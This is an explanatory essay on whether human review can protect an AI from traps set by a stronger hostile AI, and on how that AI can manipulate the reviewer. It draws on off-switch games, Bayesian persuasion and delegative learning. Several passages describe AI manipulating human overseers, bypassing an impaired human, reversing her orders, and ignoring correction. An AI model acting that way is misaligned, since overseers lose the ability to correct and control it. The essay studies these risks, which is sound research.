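# Human oversight against traps set by a stronger AI, and the manipulation of the overseer

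## The proposal and the objection

Human oversight of an AI system means that a person can inspect what the system is about to do, and can stop it or change it. Most writing on the subject treats oversight as protection against the system itself, which may be pursuing the wrong goal. Oversight may also protect the system. An AI dealing with a stronger, hostile AI may move into a position from which it cannot recover, and a human watching its moves might stop it in time. But the hostile AI can manipulate the human too. Once she believes that intervening always protects the weaker AI, she intervenes whether or not anything is wrong, and the weaker AI can no longer use her interventions to judge whether it is in danger.

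The proposal and the objection both appear in scattered forum discussions of AI safety, but several of their parts have identifiable sources, mostly in work on related problems.

### A contract negotiation

Suppose the owner of a small machine shop has an AI negotiate a ten-year supply contract with a large buyer. The buyer also uses an AI, which is a much better negotiator than hers. The owner sees every clause before her AI commits to it, and she can approve, strike, or replace it.

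The shop's AI is the *defended AI*. It acts in the contest, and the human is there to protect it. The buyer's AI is the *opponent*. The owner is the *reviewer* (sometimes called the "overseer"), the human who sees the proposed actions and may stop or replace them. An *override* is her decision to stop or replace an action.

Now the opponent asks for a clause that ties production to the shop's present address, with a heavy penalty for moving. The defended AI sees no problem with it, since the shop has been there for twenty years. But the landlord has told the owner that the building will be demolished in three years, and the opponent has found the demolition application in the city's planning files. If the clause stays in the contract, the penalty will bankrupt the shop. The clause is a *trap*, meaning an action or state after which no later play can make up the loss.

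### Why trial and error fails

In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the AI safety researcher Vanessa Kosoy formally defines a trap in terms of *regret*, the gap between what an agent earns and what the best possible policy would earn in the same environment. An agent that learns its environment eventually stops making mistakes, so its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds and its average regret per round shrinks towards zero. A trap is a state that "forces a linear lower bound on regret", meaning that the agent permanently falls behind the best policy by at least some fixed amount per round. This definition does not require an opponent. Steven Byrnes, in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* (2021), describes a trap more simply as an irreversibly bad action.

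Kosoy's example has two states and two actions. In the starting state, action a gives a reward of 1 per round. Action b moves the agent to the other state, where it gets 0 forever, whatever it does. An agent that tries b on round 10 of 1,000 learns what b does, but it ends up with about 10 points because it can't use what it learned to earn more.

Avoiding b does not work in general, because in a mirror-image environment a is the fatal action and b is the good one. The agent must act on round one, before it can observe anything that distinguishes the two environments. If it picks b with probability p, it can expect to lose about a share p of everything in the original environment and about 1 − p in the mirror image, so its expected loss is at least about half in one of them. A better learning algorithm does not help, because the agent needs to know something about the environment before it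 starts.

Much of the theory of reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from rewards, avoids the problem by assuming either that no mistake is fatal or that the agent starts afresh after each episode. Kosoy notes that algorithms with good guarantees of the second kind eventually enter every trap they encounter. That may be fine in a simulator, but it doesn't help with steering a spaceship or performing surgery, Kosoy's examples, if the simulator leaves out something that matters in the real task.

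A ten-year contract resembles the surgery, and the opponent makes matters worse. In Kosoy's setting a trap lies wherever the environment happens to have one. An opponent can put it where the defended AI's judgement is weakest, so a long run of harmless clauses is poor evidence that the next one is harmless. (The word also has a newer and broader use: Google DeepMind researchers write of "AI agent traps", hostile material in an agent's environment, and one of their six categories targets the human supervisor, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps*.)

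### The premises of the proposal

If the AI needs prior knowledge, a person who already does the task without disaster is an obvious place to get it. Kosoy argues this in general terms. For any task that people can accomplish, the knowledge exists, and since much of it is partly intuitive and hard to write down, a human in the loop may pass it on better than a formal specification would. Applied to a contest with a stronger AI, the proposal has three premises:

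1. The reviewer knows of some dangers that the defended AI does not.
2. The reviewer's errors differ from the defended AI's errors.
3. The defended AI can use the override.

Premise 1 can hold even if the owner is a far worse negotiator than her AI, as long as she knows a fact like the landlord's remark. The point goes back at least to a footnote by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a mathematical model of whether a robot will let a human switch it off. They write that even a robot that knew exactly what the human wanted could choose a disastrous course if it lacked "some key datum" that the human has.

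Premise 2 is about judgement. If the owner and her AI misjudge the same clauses, her review adds little, however much she knows. If their errors differ, the opponent has to find a clause that fools both of them. There is some reason to expect their errors to differ. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) reports that the superhuman Go program KataGo misjudges large circular groups of stones badly enough for an amateur to beat it, though it took a specially trained adversary program to expose the weakness.

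The reasoning for premise 3 comes from the off-switch model. The robot can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or announce its action and wait for her response. If she blocks exactly those actions that would harm her, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, because her response shows whether the action is good or bad. An override therefore both stops an action and provides evidence about it. In a long contest, the evidence may be more useful. Striking a clause stops only that clause, but an AI that takes the strike as a sign of hidden danger can recheck every clause that mentions the premises, or ask the owner what she knows.

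Premise 3 does not follow from premise 1, because an AI does not always have reason to listen more to a human who knows more. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the model to cases where the human and the AI see different things. In one example, a game about deleting a file, giving the human strictly more informative observations makes the AI wait for her strictly less often under optimal play.

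The idea of using a human to guard against traps predates any discussion of hostile opponents. Kosoy takes the basic set-up, in which an agent may hand a decision to an advisor, from 1997 work by Clouse, who called it "ask for help". *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, an essay that Kosoy posted in 2017, already presents the advisor as a way to explore without falling into traps. The traps in these texts are features of the environment. Only the forum discussions cover the version in which a stronger AI sets them on purpose.

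### The steps of the objection

Someone who raises the objection can grant all three premises as they stand on the first day of the negotiation. The trouble comes afterwards:

1. The opponent can reach the reviewer.
2. The opponent is better at persuading than the reviewer is at resisting.
3. The opponent convinces the reviewer that overriding protects the defended AI.
4. The reviewer then overrides with or without a trap.

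In the story, step 1 is hard to prevent. The buyer's AI drafts the buyer's emails, the cover note on each version of the contract and the script for the friendly phone call. It can also reach the owner through the clauses, since she reads them. She could refuse all other contact, but she would then know less about the deal, and she was included for her knowledge. Step 2 is an empirical claim about persuasion, and some participants in the forum discussions add that attack is easier than defence in this area.

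Step 3 distinguishes the objection from an ordinary story of bribery or betrayal, because the opponent doesn't need to turn the owner against her own AI. It only has to tell her things she is already inclined to believe, for instance that negotiating AIs are too eager to close a deal, or that a careful owner strikes whatever she is unsure of. She remains loyal and would say that she was doing her job, and for any single clause she might be right.

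An override is *informative* if it is more likely when there is a trap than when there is none. Before the opponent manipulated the owner, a struck clause meant that she had seen something. Now she strikes both the address clause and the packaging clause. If she strikes four clauses in ten regardless of danger, her overrides give her AI as little information as if she struck them all. If she is still somewhat more likely to strike the dangerous ones, her overrides carry some information, so step 4 is a matter of degree.

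Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already described what this means for the AI. If the human's choice is random and unrelated to the action's value, the robot can never expect to do better by waiting than by taking the better of its other two options. Their point was about how to model people, and nobody in their game manipulates the human, although they name deception and coercion among the real-world complications that their simple model represents.

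Much then depends on whether the defended AI notices the change. If it does, it stops treating the owner's overrides as evidence and is no better off than it was without a reviewer. If it must still obey her, it is worse off, because it loses good clauses along with bad ones. If it doesn't notice, it keeps treating every strike as a warning and retreats from sound positions, which lets the opponent steer it through the owner.

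The early text closest to the objection is a comment by the forum writer Wei Dai under Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), a post about whether humans with AI help can match whatever an unaligned AI does to gain influence. Dai argued that an AI that respects its user's mistakes will do much worse than one that understands the user's real goals and plans how to achieve them, especially when unaligned AIs are around to exploit human errors. Christiano replied that he had in mind broad wishes, such as staying in control of a company and its profits, and an AI that serves such wishes has some room to question a mistaken order. Dai's comment is about human error in general and leaves out step 3. Kosoy's 2017 essay also comes near the objection, since it counts manipulation of the operator among the events that "corrupt" an advisor, after which the advisor's choices are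 no longer a useful signal. Neither text contains the full chain, in which a loyal reviewer overrides because she believes it helps.

### Three ways for the review to fail

The owner may miss the trap even if nobody manipulates her. The landlord may never have mentioned the demolition, or the danger may come from an interaction between clauses 4, 19 and 31 that she cannot follow. Her overrides keep their meaning, but her AI cannot treat her silence as proof of safety. Kosoy's 2019 result excludes this case by assuming that the advisor never takes an action that leads into a trap. The advisor in the 2017 essay only tends to choose well, and when a reader asked whether such an advisor might fall into the trap, Kosoy agreed that the probability is positive.

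The four steps lead to a different failure, in which her overrides become uninformative. The shop may well escape the address clause, because she strikes it along with everything else. Anyone who counted only the traps avoided would think her an excellent reviewer. But she has also thrown out good clauses, and the AI can no longer tell from her overrides which of its proposals were dangerous.

The override can also be the step that leads into the trap. Say the defended AI proposes a right to leave the contract after two years, and the opponent persuades the owner that exit clauses invite lawsuits. She strikes the clause, and the shop now faces ten years of terms it cannot meet, although her AI's proposal was safe. If she does this regularly, her overrides become evidence that a proposal is safe, because she is more likely to override safe proposals than dangerous ones. An AI that knew this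 could benefit from her errors. A reviewer who can only veto gives the opponent less to work with than one who can also write new clauses, but striking one protective clause is enough to do the damage.

### When the defended AI manipulates the reviewer

So far the manipulator has been an outsider, but much of the literature is about an AI that manipulates the people whose job is to control it. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) argues that misaligned models have strong incentives to try this and are likely to succeed unless developers take further precautions. The robot's first option in the off-switch model, to bypass the human by whatever means, also includes this kind of manipulation.

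The two cases differ in how the AI reaches the owner and what can be done about it, though they may feel the same to her because in both a more capable AI is steering her toward a particular decision. Her own AI writes the proposals she reads, so it needs no outside channel, and its developers can monitor or retrain it. People on the shop's side can't retrain the buyer's AI, so they can only limit how it reaches her or help her deal with it.

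But one case can turn into the other. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot's reason to wait for a human weakens as the human's decisions get worse. In their example, it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool to offer the child an off switch. If an opponent impairs the owner's judgement, the defended AI is in the same position as that car, and has grounds to go around her or to talk her out of her new belief with whatever argument works. Two AIs are then pressing the owner, each telling her that the other is the danger, and she has to decide which one to believe using the judgement that the opponent has been manipulating.

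## How much an override tells the AI

Suppose that one in ten of the clauses the shop's AI proposes is a trap. Before anyone manipulates the owner, she strikes 80% of the traps and 5% of the safe clauses. Out of 1,000 proposals, she strikes 80 of the 100 traps and 45 of the 900 safe clauses. The chance that a clause is a trap therefore rises from 10% to 64% (80 of 125) if she strikes it and falls to 2.3% (20 of 875) if she lets it through.

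Bayes' rule gives the same result in a form that applies to other cases. The odds of a trap after an override equal the odds before it times the rate at which she overrides traps, divided by the rate at which she overrides safe moves. Here the odds start at 1 to 9 and the ratio of the rates is 80/5, or 16, so the odds after an override are 16 to 9.

If the opponent talks her into striking half of the traps and half of the safe clauses, the ratio is 1, and a strike doesn't change the odds that a clause is a trap. If she instead strikes 5% of the traps and 80% of the safe clauses, the ratio is 1/16, and a struck clause is much less likely to be a trap than it seemed before the strike.

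| The owner strikes | Chance of a trap if she strikes | Chance of a trap if she lets it pass |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of traps, 5% of safe clauses | 64% | 2.3% |
| 50% of traps, 50% of safe clauses | 10% | 10% |
| 5% of traps, 80% of safe clauses | 0.7% | 35% |

An owner who approves most traps and strikes most safe clauses greatly harms an AI that obeys her. But an AI that knows her pattern can do the opposite, keeping the clauses she strikes and dropping those she approves. It then avoids 95% of the traps and gives up 20% of the safe clauses, so it avoids more traps than it would with the sound reviewer. An opponent that expects the AI to know the pattern does better if it gets her to strike traps and safe clauses at equal rates, because her overrides then don't help the AI tell them apart.

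The opponent gains more from manipulating the owner if the AI is unsure whether she is a sound reviewer or a reversed one. If the AI thinks the two are equally likely, it expects her to strike 42.5% of the traps and 42.5% of the safe clauses, so a strike leaves the chance of a trap at 10%. Over a long negotiation it could count her strikes, since a sound reviewer strikes 12.5% of all clauses and a reversed one 72.5%. An opponent with fine control over her could defeat the count by getting her to strike 12.5% of the traps and 12.5% of the safe clauses. Her overall rate would look normal, and an AI that still trusted her would put the chance of a trap at 64% after each strike when it was really 10%. To notice, the AI would have to learn which of the struck clauses had been traps, and it can rarely learn that about a clause that never enters the contract.

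How much a shift matters depends on the stakes. If a trap costs L times what a safe clause gains, and refusing a clause costs nothing, the AI should accept a clause only when the chance of a trap is below 1/(1 + L). With L = 5 the limit is about 17%, so the AI would accept an unreviewed clause with a 10% chance of being a trap, but a sound reviewer's strike would stop it. With L = 20 the limit is just under 5%, so the AI should accept a clause only if the owner has reviewed it and not struck it, which lowers the chance of a trap to 2.3%. If an opponent makes her strikes uninformative, her silence becomes uninformative too, and the AI has to refuse every clause, which doesn't help a shop that needs the contract.

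### When deferring pays

The off-switch game makes the same point in terms of the AI's choice. The AI's action has some value U to the human, who knows U, while the AI has only a probability distribution over it. Acting yields U and switching off yields 0. Deferring yields U if the human allows the action and 0 if she doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the AI thinks U could be either positive or negative, and the human blocks exactly the harmful actions, deferring is strictly better than acting or switching off.

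Suppose an AI can take an action worth +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4. Acting at once yields 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average. Deferring to a human who never errs yields 0.6, because she allows the good action and stops the bad one. If she errs at rate e in both directions, she allows the good action with probability 1 − e and the bad one with probability e, so deferring yields 0.6(1 − e) − 0.4e, or 0.6 − e. At e = 0.4, deferring yields 0.2, the same as acting at once.

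At e = 0.4, the human's override is still informative, because it raises the chance that the action is bad from 40% to 50%. Overrides stop changing the estimate only at e = 0.5, but between 0.4 and 0.5 the change is too small to make stopping the better choice. Deferring makes sense only if her choice carries enough information to change what the AI should do. The opponent can therefore remove the AI's reason to defer without making her overrides uninformative.

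For a robot whose belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive the advantage of deferring in general:

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π′ is the rate at which the human's probability of allowing an action rises with the action's value, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The term with |μ| is what the robot would lose by deferring if the off switch were triggered at random, for example by a lightning strike. The term with σ² is what it gains because her choice depends on U. If manipulation makes her choice independent of U, π′ is zero and only the loss remains. If she becomes more likely to stop an action as its value rises, π′ is negative and both terms are losses from deferring.

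The formula also shows a difficulty unrelated to manipulation. The gain grows with σ², the robot's uncertainty, and the shop's AI had very little uncertainty about the address clause. If the owner is even slightly unreliable, an AI that is confident in a clause has no reason to ask her about it. The result assumes that the AI's confidence is accurate. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists this as a condition for deference, along with a sufficiently rational human. An opponent will look for clauses where the AI is confident and wrong. Making the AI doubt everything would restore its incentive to ask, but in simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra doubt reduced that value more when the robot had more actions to choose from.

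"The Off-Switch Game" also acknowledges that its model is limited by the assumption that the human is the robot's only source of information about U. With other sources, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it can elsewhere, and then decide. In a contest, some of those sources may belong to the opponent.

The off-switch game assumes a mild form of human error. The human is *noisily rational*, meaning that she errs mostly when little is at stake. With the noise parameter at 1, she lets through an action worth −0.5 about 38% of the time and an action worth −5 less than 1% of the time. An opponent would want the reverse, a reviewer who is careful about packaging and careless about the one clause that can ruin the shop. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) uses a more general model of error, but it still leaves out an opponent who chooses where the human errs.

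### Obeying an override and weighing it

In the off-switch game, the robot decides whether to listen before the human speaks, and once it has deferred, her decision stands. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) let the robot hear the order first and then decide whether to follow it. They prove that a robot which uses her orders to estimate what she wants, and acts on the best estimate, never does worse on average than one that always obeys. It does strictly better unless she is perfectly rational. This is because it can still follow the order, and does something else only when that looks better.

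In the example with +1 and −1, an AI that must obey gets 0.6 − e, which falls to −0.4 if the human is always wrong. An AI that weighs her response and knows e can follow her (0.6 − e), ignore her (0.2) or do the opposite of what she says (e − 0.4). In a design between these two, the human can veto any action, but the AI can also drop an action she approves, so it gets the larger of 0.6 − e and 0.

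| Human's error rate e | Must obey | Must accept vetoes only | May weigh, knows e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 1 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |

An opponent hurts the weighing AI most by pushing the human's error rate to between 0.4 and 0.6. The AI then gets 0.2, the same as with no reviewer, so it loses only the benefit of review. The obedient AI can lose a full point, from 0.6 to −0.4, without the opponent tampering with the AI itself.

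All of this depends on the AI knowing e. If it believes that the human is reliable when she is always wrong, it obeys her and gets −0.4, as the obedient AI does. If it believes that she is always wrong when she is reliable, it reverses her good decisions and also gets −0.4. So the opponent can also target a weighing AI's estimate of e, by leaving the human alone and planting evidence that someone has manipulated her.

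Milli and colleagues found a related weakness in simulations where the robot's model of the human's preferences left out some of the things she cared about. The robot obeyed less than it should have and could end up worse off than if it had obeyed blindly. The address clause is a similar case, because if the AI's model of the shop leaves out the loss of the building, the owner's decision to strike it looks like a whim.

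They propose a test for such gaps. The robot obeys for a while (ten orders, in their simulation) and checks how often an estimate based on a single order would have led it to do what that order said. If that happens too rarely, the robot concludes that its model is missing something and goes on obeying. If a hostile AI is involved, however, orders that the robot can't explain may mean either that the owner knows something it doesn't or that somebody has misled her. The test can't distinguish between these cases, and in the second the robot should obey less.

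An AI that is allowed to weigh an override may ignore it because of a fault of its own. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows the harm this can do in a small game. The AI can take a safe option worth 1 or a gamble that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and only the human knows which. In one game in ten, a sign error in the AI's reward function makes the AI value the gamble at 2 or 54, so it gambles regardless of what the human tells it. It therefore loses 50 points in 5% of all games, which is enough to make the expected result negative for every strategy the human could adopt.

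A shutdown button doesn't help if the AI decides whether to respond to it. If the programmers hard-code the response, the human can order the safe option and then a shutdown, which yields 1 with a sound AI and 0 with a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. Even then, the protection fails if the faulty AI bypasses the point where the human can press the button.

In Carey's game, the human is reliable and the AI is faulty, whereas in the objection to human review, the AI is sound and the opponent has misled the human. A designer has to choose between obedience and judgement before knowing whether the human or the AI will fail, and both might. Final vetoes look like a reasonable compromise because they keep the human's power to stop a faulty AI and, in the table above, never take the result below zero. The AI can still judge what a veto implies about its other proposals.

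But the zero depends on shutdown being harmless. Carey and Everitt make this assumption explicit in *Human Control* (2023). They prove that an AI's policy leaves the human no worse off, on average, than a neutral baseline if it meets three conditions. The AI shuts down whenever she asks (*obedience*). It ensures that she asks whenever, given what she knows, continuing would be worse than stopping (*vigilance*). And shutting down does no harm on average (*caution*). Vigilance allows her to ask for shutdown more often than necessary, so a human who overrides everything would satisfy it, although her overrides carry no information.

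The theorem explains why uninformative overrides are tolerable in some settings. If an AI is drafting advertising copy and nobody minds a delay, a reviewer who rejects too much is only a nuisance. But in a contest, stopping is a move and can lose, as when the owner strikes the exit clause.

Carey and Everitt also describe a chatbot that manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what the user asks. It still shuts down when it should, because it has worked out what the user really wants. The outcome can be good, but the user no longer controls it. The same is true of an AI that correctly reverses the instructions of an owner whom somebody else has manipulated. From outside, that AI would be hard to distinguish from one that had simply stopped taking orders.

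Some designers prefer that deference not depend on how informative the human is. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks the AI's values in strict order of priority, so that it accepts correction even when it has no doubt about what the human wants. This deals with the faulty AI but does not help the misled reviewer. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a *corrigible* agent, which defers to legitimate principals, from a *submissive* one, which follows anyone's instructions, including malicious ones. That distinction does not help much either, because the owner is the legitimate principal and means well.

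### What honest evidence can do to a reviewer

So far e has been a number that the opponent can set freely. Economists have studied how far one party can sway another who reasons correctly and knows what the first is doing. In the main example of *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), a prosecutor wants a conviction and a judge wants the right verdict. Both initially put the chance that the defendant is guilty at 30%, and the judge convicts if the evidence raises it to 50%. The prosecutor chooses which investigation to run, but by law he must report the full outcome.

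The judge always acquits without an investigation and convicts 30% of the time with a perfect one. The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty and does so with probability 3/7 when he is innocent. It points to guilt in 60% of cases (all of the 30% who are guilty and 3/7 of the 70% who are innocent). Half of these defendants are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She therefore convicts 60% of the time, even though she knows that 70% of defendants are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. His only constraint is that her beliefs after the evidence must average out to her belief before it. Here she puts the probability of guilt at 50% in 60% of cases and at zero in the rest, which averages to 30%.

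The same arithmetic applies to the owner. Suppose she strikes a clause only if she thinks it at least 50% likely to be a trap, and the opponent, limited to honest evidence, wants as many strikes as possible. Its best choice is a test that flags every trap and one safe clause in nine. Out of 1,000 clauses, the test flags 200, and she strikes them all. She loses a fifth of the clauses, but half of those she strikes are traps, so her overrides remain highly informative. More generally, suppose her starting belief is accurate and she needs a probability of at least t before she strikes. Then honest evidence can't make her strike more than a share 0.1/t of the clauses, and each clause she strikes is a trap with probability at least t.

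The objection therefore needs its third step as well as selective honesty about traps. If the owner comes to believe that striking a clause protects her AI whether or not there is a trap, her estimate of the danger needn't change, but t falls because she now thinks a needless strike does no harm. Once t is at or below 10%, she strikes clauses without any evidence against them. Kamenica and Gentzkow rule this out by assuming that the sender can't affect the receiver's payoffs. Their sender also can't distort or conceal a result once it is in.

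Honest evidence works better for getting traps past the owner. Suppose 100 of 1,000 clauses are traps, and she approves a clause only if the chance that it is a trap is 5% or less. Without more evidence, she would refuse them all. The opponent can offer a test that flags 53 of the traps and clears the other 947 clauses, including 47 traps. Each cleared clause now has just under a 5% chance of being a trap, so she approves it. Nearly half the traps get through without the opponent saying anything false, and by the owner's own reckoning she is no worse off than if she had refused every clause.

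Tadepalli (2022), in *Bayesian Persuasion?*, asked whether the Bayesian persuasion framework could help people learn from a persuasive AI. Eric Neyman replied that the bigger problem is getting an AI to tell the truth, which the framework assumes it does. Charlie Steiner also replied that an AI's moves might get the judge to do something other than update her beliefs by Bayes' rule. Both doubts are stronger for a hostile AI, whose reward function the people on the shop's side can't choose.

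### Successors of the off-switch game

Later models relax some of the off-switch game's assumptions, including the assumption that the human knows everything relevant. In the simplest example from *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, an AI has code for deleting files. The human knows whether her computer's operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the AI knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely. Legacy code is worth +3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0, while modern code is worth −5 on version 1.0 and +5 on version 2.0.

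If the AI always asks, the human does best to allow the code only on version 2.0, which yields 1 on average. The pair gets 1.75 if the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, because the human can then infer from the question that the code is modern. In general, an AI that knows nothing relevant beyond what the human knows can always defer, and an AI that knows everything the human knows never needs to defer.

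An override in this setting tells the AI very little. By striking the address clause, the owner gives the AI one bit of information, while telling it about the demolition would convey the fact itself. Letting the human and the AI communicate never lowers the best payoff they can reach, but it can make the AI defer less. In one constructed case, an AI that always asks the human almost never does so once a single message is added to its vocabulary. If the human doesn't realise that a question from the AI is itself evidence, giving her more information can make both worse off.

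*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) models a game in which the human and the AI each have private information, and asking and overseeing both carry a penalty. In one of its two-state cases, an AI that asks regardless of what it has observed doesn't change the human's beliefs. She either lets the action go ahead, and the pair has incurred a penalty for no benefit, or shuts down a good proposal. The owner's strikes have a similar problem, since an override that comes regardless of danger also gives the AI no information about the danger.

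These models assume that the human and the AI want the same thing. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* also assumes a single round, free human feedback, a rational human, and a game whose rules both players know. A manipulator who secretly influences the human violates at least the last two assumptions. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) comes closer to modeling a contest. It studies a two-player game in which a human can intervene, and derives ways to make the defending agent accept intervention. Its method also relies on the agents' uncertainty, in this case about which kind of game they are playing.

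*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) extends the off-switch game to many rounds. In each round the AI chooses to *play* (act on its own) or *ask*, and at the same moment the human chooses to *trust* or *oversee*. If the AI asks and the human oversees, she can replace the action or shut the AI down. The paper's main theorem is that if the AI gains by playing instead of asking in some state, that choice can't make the human worse off.

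The theorem assumes that the game is a *Markov potential game*, in which one shared function tracks what each player gains or loses by changing strategy. It also assumes that, apart from that shared function, the human does not benefit from the AI asking more often. The guarantee weakens quickly when interests diverge. If each player's reward differs from a common one by up to κ per round, the human can lose up to 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight players give to the next round relative to the present one. With γ = 0.99, that is 400κ.

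Overman and Bayati tested the model on 144 scenarios in which an AI assistant uses tools such as email or a smart lock. Language models with about 30 billion parameters played both the AI and the "human". After training, the AI asked in 99.4% of risky states and 3.9% of safe ones, and the simulated human chose to oversee in 99.8% of risky states and 2.7% of safe ones. If 10% of all states were risky, a state the human chose to oversee would have about an 80% chance of being risky, compared with 64% for the sound reviewer. But the two models had learned together from a shared reward, and nobody was trying to mislead either of them.

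The human in this game can't override the AI when it plays. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to study what makes an AI ask of its own accord. Under the same rule, the shop's AI would show the owner only the clauses it had doubts about, and it had no doubts about the address.

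## Learning to avoid traps with a human advisor

Vanessa Kosoy's *delegative reinforcement learning* has a stricter rule for when an AI should ask. The AI keeps a list of hypotheses about its environment and the human who advises it. It acts alone only if the human might have taken the same action under every hypothesis the AI still takes seriously. The shop's AI could be confident in the address clause and still have to ask about it if, under even one of those hypotheses, the owner would refuse it.

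### When the agent asks

In Kosoy's 2019 version, the agent starts with N hypotheses and considers them equally likely. Each one describes how the environment responds to actions and how the advisor behaves in it. In every round the agent either acts or delegates. If it delegates, the advisor chooses the action, and the agent sees her choice and what follows from it. The procedure has four steps:

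1. At the start of each block of rounds, the agent draws one hypothesis at random, weighted by its current probabilities, and adopts the best long-term policy for it.
2. Before each action, it checks every hypothesis it has not discarded. If the advisor would never take this action under one of them, the agent delegates. Otherwise it acts.
3. It updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule, using the new state and, if it delegated, the advisor's choice.
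4. It discards every hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η. If it discards the one it was following, it spends the rest of the block on actions that pass the check in step 2, and delegates when there are none.

In step 2, the agent treats an action as safe if the advisor might take it, because the method assumes that she never takes an action that leads into a trap. The agent doesn't need a description of danger, or to have seen her take the action. According to a correction that Kosoy supplied for *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety*, the AI only has to be fairly confident that the human could do it in this situation. The threshold in step 4 allows small risks. Without it, one far-fetched hypothesis could keep the agent asking for a very long time.

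In the first of the two environments described at the start, action a is good and b is fatal, and in the second the reverse is true. Suppose the agent draws the first hypothesis and wants to play a. The advisor would never play a under the second hypothesis, so the agent delegates to her. When she plays a, this single delegation reduces the probability of the second hypothesis to zero, which the agent could not have done safely by trying a itself, and it plays a from then on.

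The address clause is harder. The AI asks about it only if its list includes a hypothesis in which the owner would refuse. A vague hypothesis is enough, such as that she knows something about the building. If there is none on the list, the AI signs without asking. Kosoy's theorem excludes this case by assuming that the true hypothesis is on the list.

### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem limits the agent's regret, its shortfall against the best possible policy. In the 2019 paper each round counts slightly less than the one before, by a factor γ. With γ = 0.999, the agent in effect plans about 1,000 rounds ahead, and in general its planning horizon h is 1/(1 − γ). If h is long enough, the average regret per round is below

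C × [N⁶ × ln N × (1/ε + A) × (τ + 1)]^(1/4) × h^(−1/4)

Here C is a constant that the paper does not compute, A is the number of actions, ε is a lower limit on the chance that the advisor takes the best action, and τ measures how much reward the agent can lose through a recoverable mistake. If the horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, the last factor shrinks to a tenth. Total regret grows as h^(3/4), more slowly than the horizon, whereas the regret of an agent stuck in a trap would grow as fast as the horizon. The number of delegations grows only as h^(1/4).

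Delegations stay rare because the agent learns from each one. It typically delegates when two hypotheses, each with probability at least η, differ on whether the advisor would ever take the action. Under one, she takes it more than a fraction ε of the time, and under the other, she never does. Her choice then gives the agent information of at least order ηε. The agent starts with uncertainty ln N, so after roughly ln N/(ηε) delegations it has no more reason to delegate. Kosoy lets η fall as h^(−1/4), which gives the growth rate above.

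The bound shows that such learning is possible, but it is far too loose to predict how well an actual system would do. With 100 hypotheses, N⁶ is a trillion, so even if C is 1, the bound rules out a total loss only for horizons of more than a trillion rounds. The designer also has to fix the horizon in advance, because the block length and the threshold depend on it.

### A nearly rational advisor

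In *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), only the advisor knows the reward. The agent has to learn from her choices what is good as well as what is safe, so the paper assumes more about her. The best action must be her most likely choice, and the more value another action would lose, the less likely she must be to take it. A parameter β sets how steeply this likelihood falls, and the theorem requires β to grow faster than t^(2/3), where t is the horizon.

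In the comments, Kosoy explains this with an environment that has three actions. Action 0 is a trap that yields nothing forever. Action 1 yields nothing in the current round and does no other harm. Action 2 yields 1. Suppose t is 1,000 and β is 100, the two-thirds power of t. Action 0 forfeits nearly everything the advisor could earn, so she almost never takes it (the probability is around e^(−100)). Action 1 forfeits only a thousandth of the total, so she prefers action 2 by a factor of just e^(0.1), picking it about 52.5% of the time and action 1 about 47.5%. A "nearly rational" advisor can therefore avoid disasters almost perfectly and still choose little better than at random when the stakes are small.

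An agent that always delegated to the advisor would get only slightly more than half of the possible reward. Suppose the agent doesn't know which of the three actions is which, so there are six possible environments. It can delegate for a while, count her choices, and then repeat the most frequent one forever. The number of observations it needs to detect a small bias in her choices grows as one over the square of that bias. Here the bias is of the order of β/t, which equals t^(−1/3) if β is t^(2/3), so the agent needs about t^(2/3) observations.

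The general argument reaches the same exponent by balancing two losses. As one of the commenters set it out, the agent acts alone only if some action has an expected loss below t^(−1/x)/β, where the designer chooses x.

- Over about t rounds of acting alone, the agent loses at most about t × t^(−1/x)/β, or t^(1 − 1/x)/β.
- If it delegates, no action was good enough under all the hypotheses together, so they must disagree about values by about the threshold. Multiplying by β turns this into a difference of about t^(−1/x) in how likely the advisor is to make each choice. The information in one observation goes as the square of that difference, t^(−2/x). There is a fixed amount to learn, so the agent delegates at most about t^(2/x) times. The advisor's imperfect choices lose about 1/β each time, or t^(2/x)/β in total.

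Delegating more often reduces the first loss and increases the second. Their sum grows most slowly when the exponents are equal, so 1 − 1/x = 2/x and x = 3. The agent then delegates about t^(2/3) times, and each loss is t^(2/3)/β, which shrinks to zero only if β grows faster than t^(2/3). Ignoring constants, the agent would delegate in 10% of rounds with a horizon of 1,000 and in 1% with a horizon of a million.

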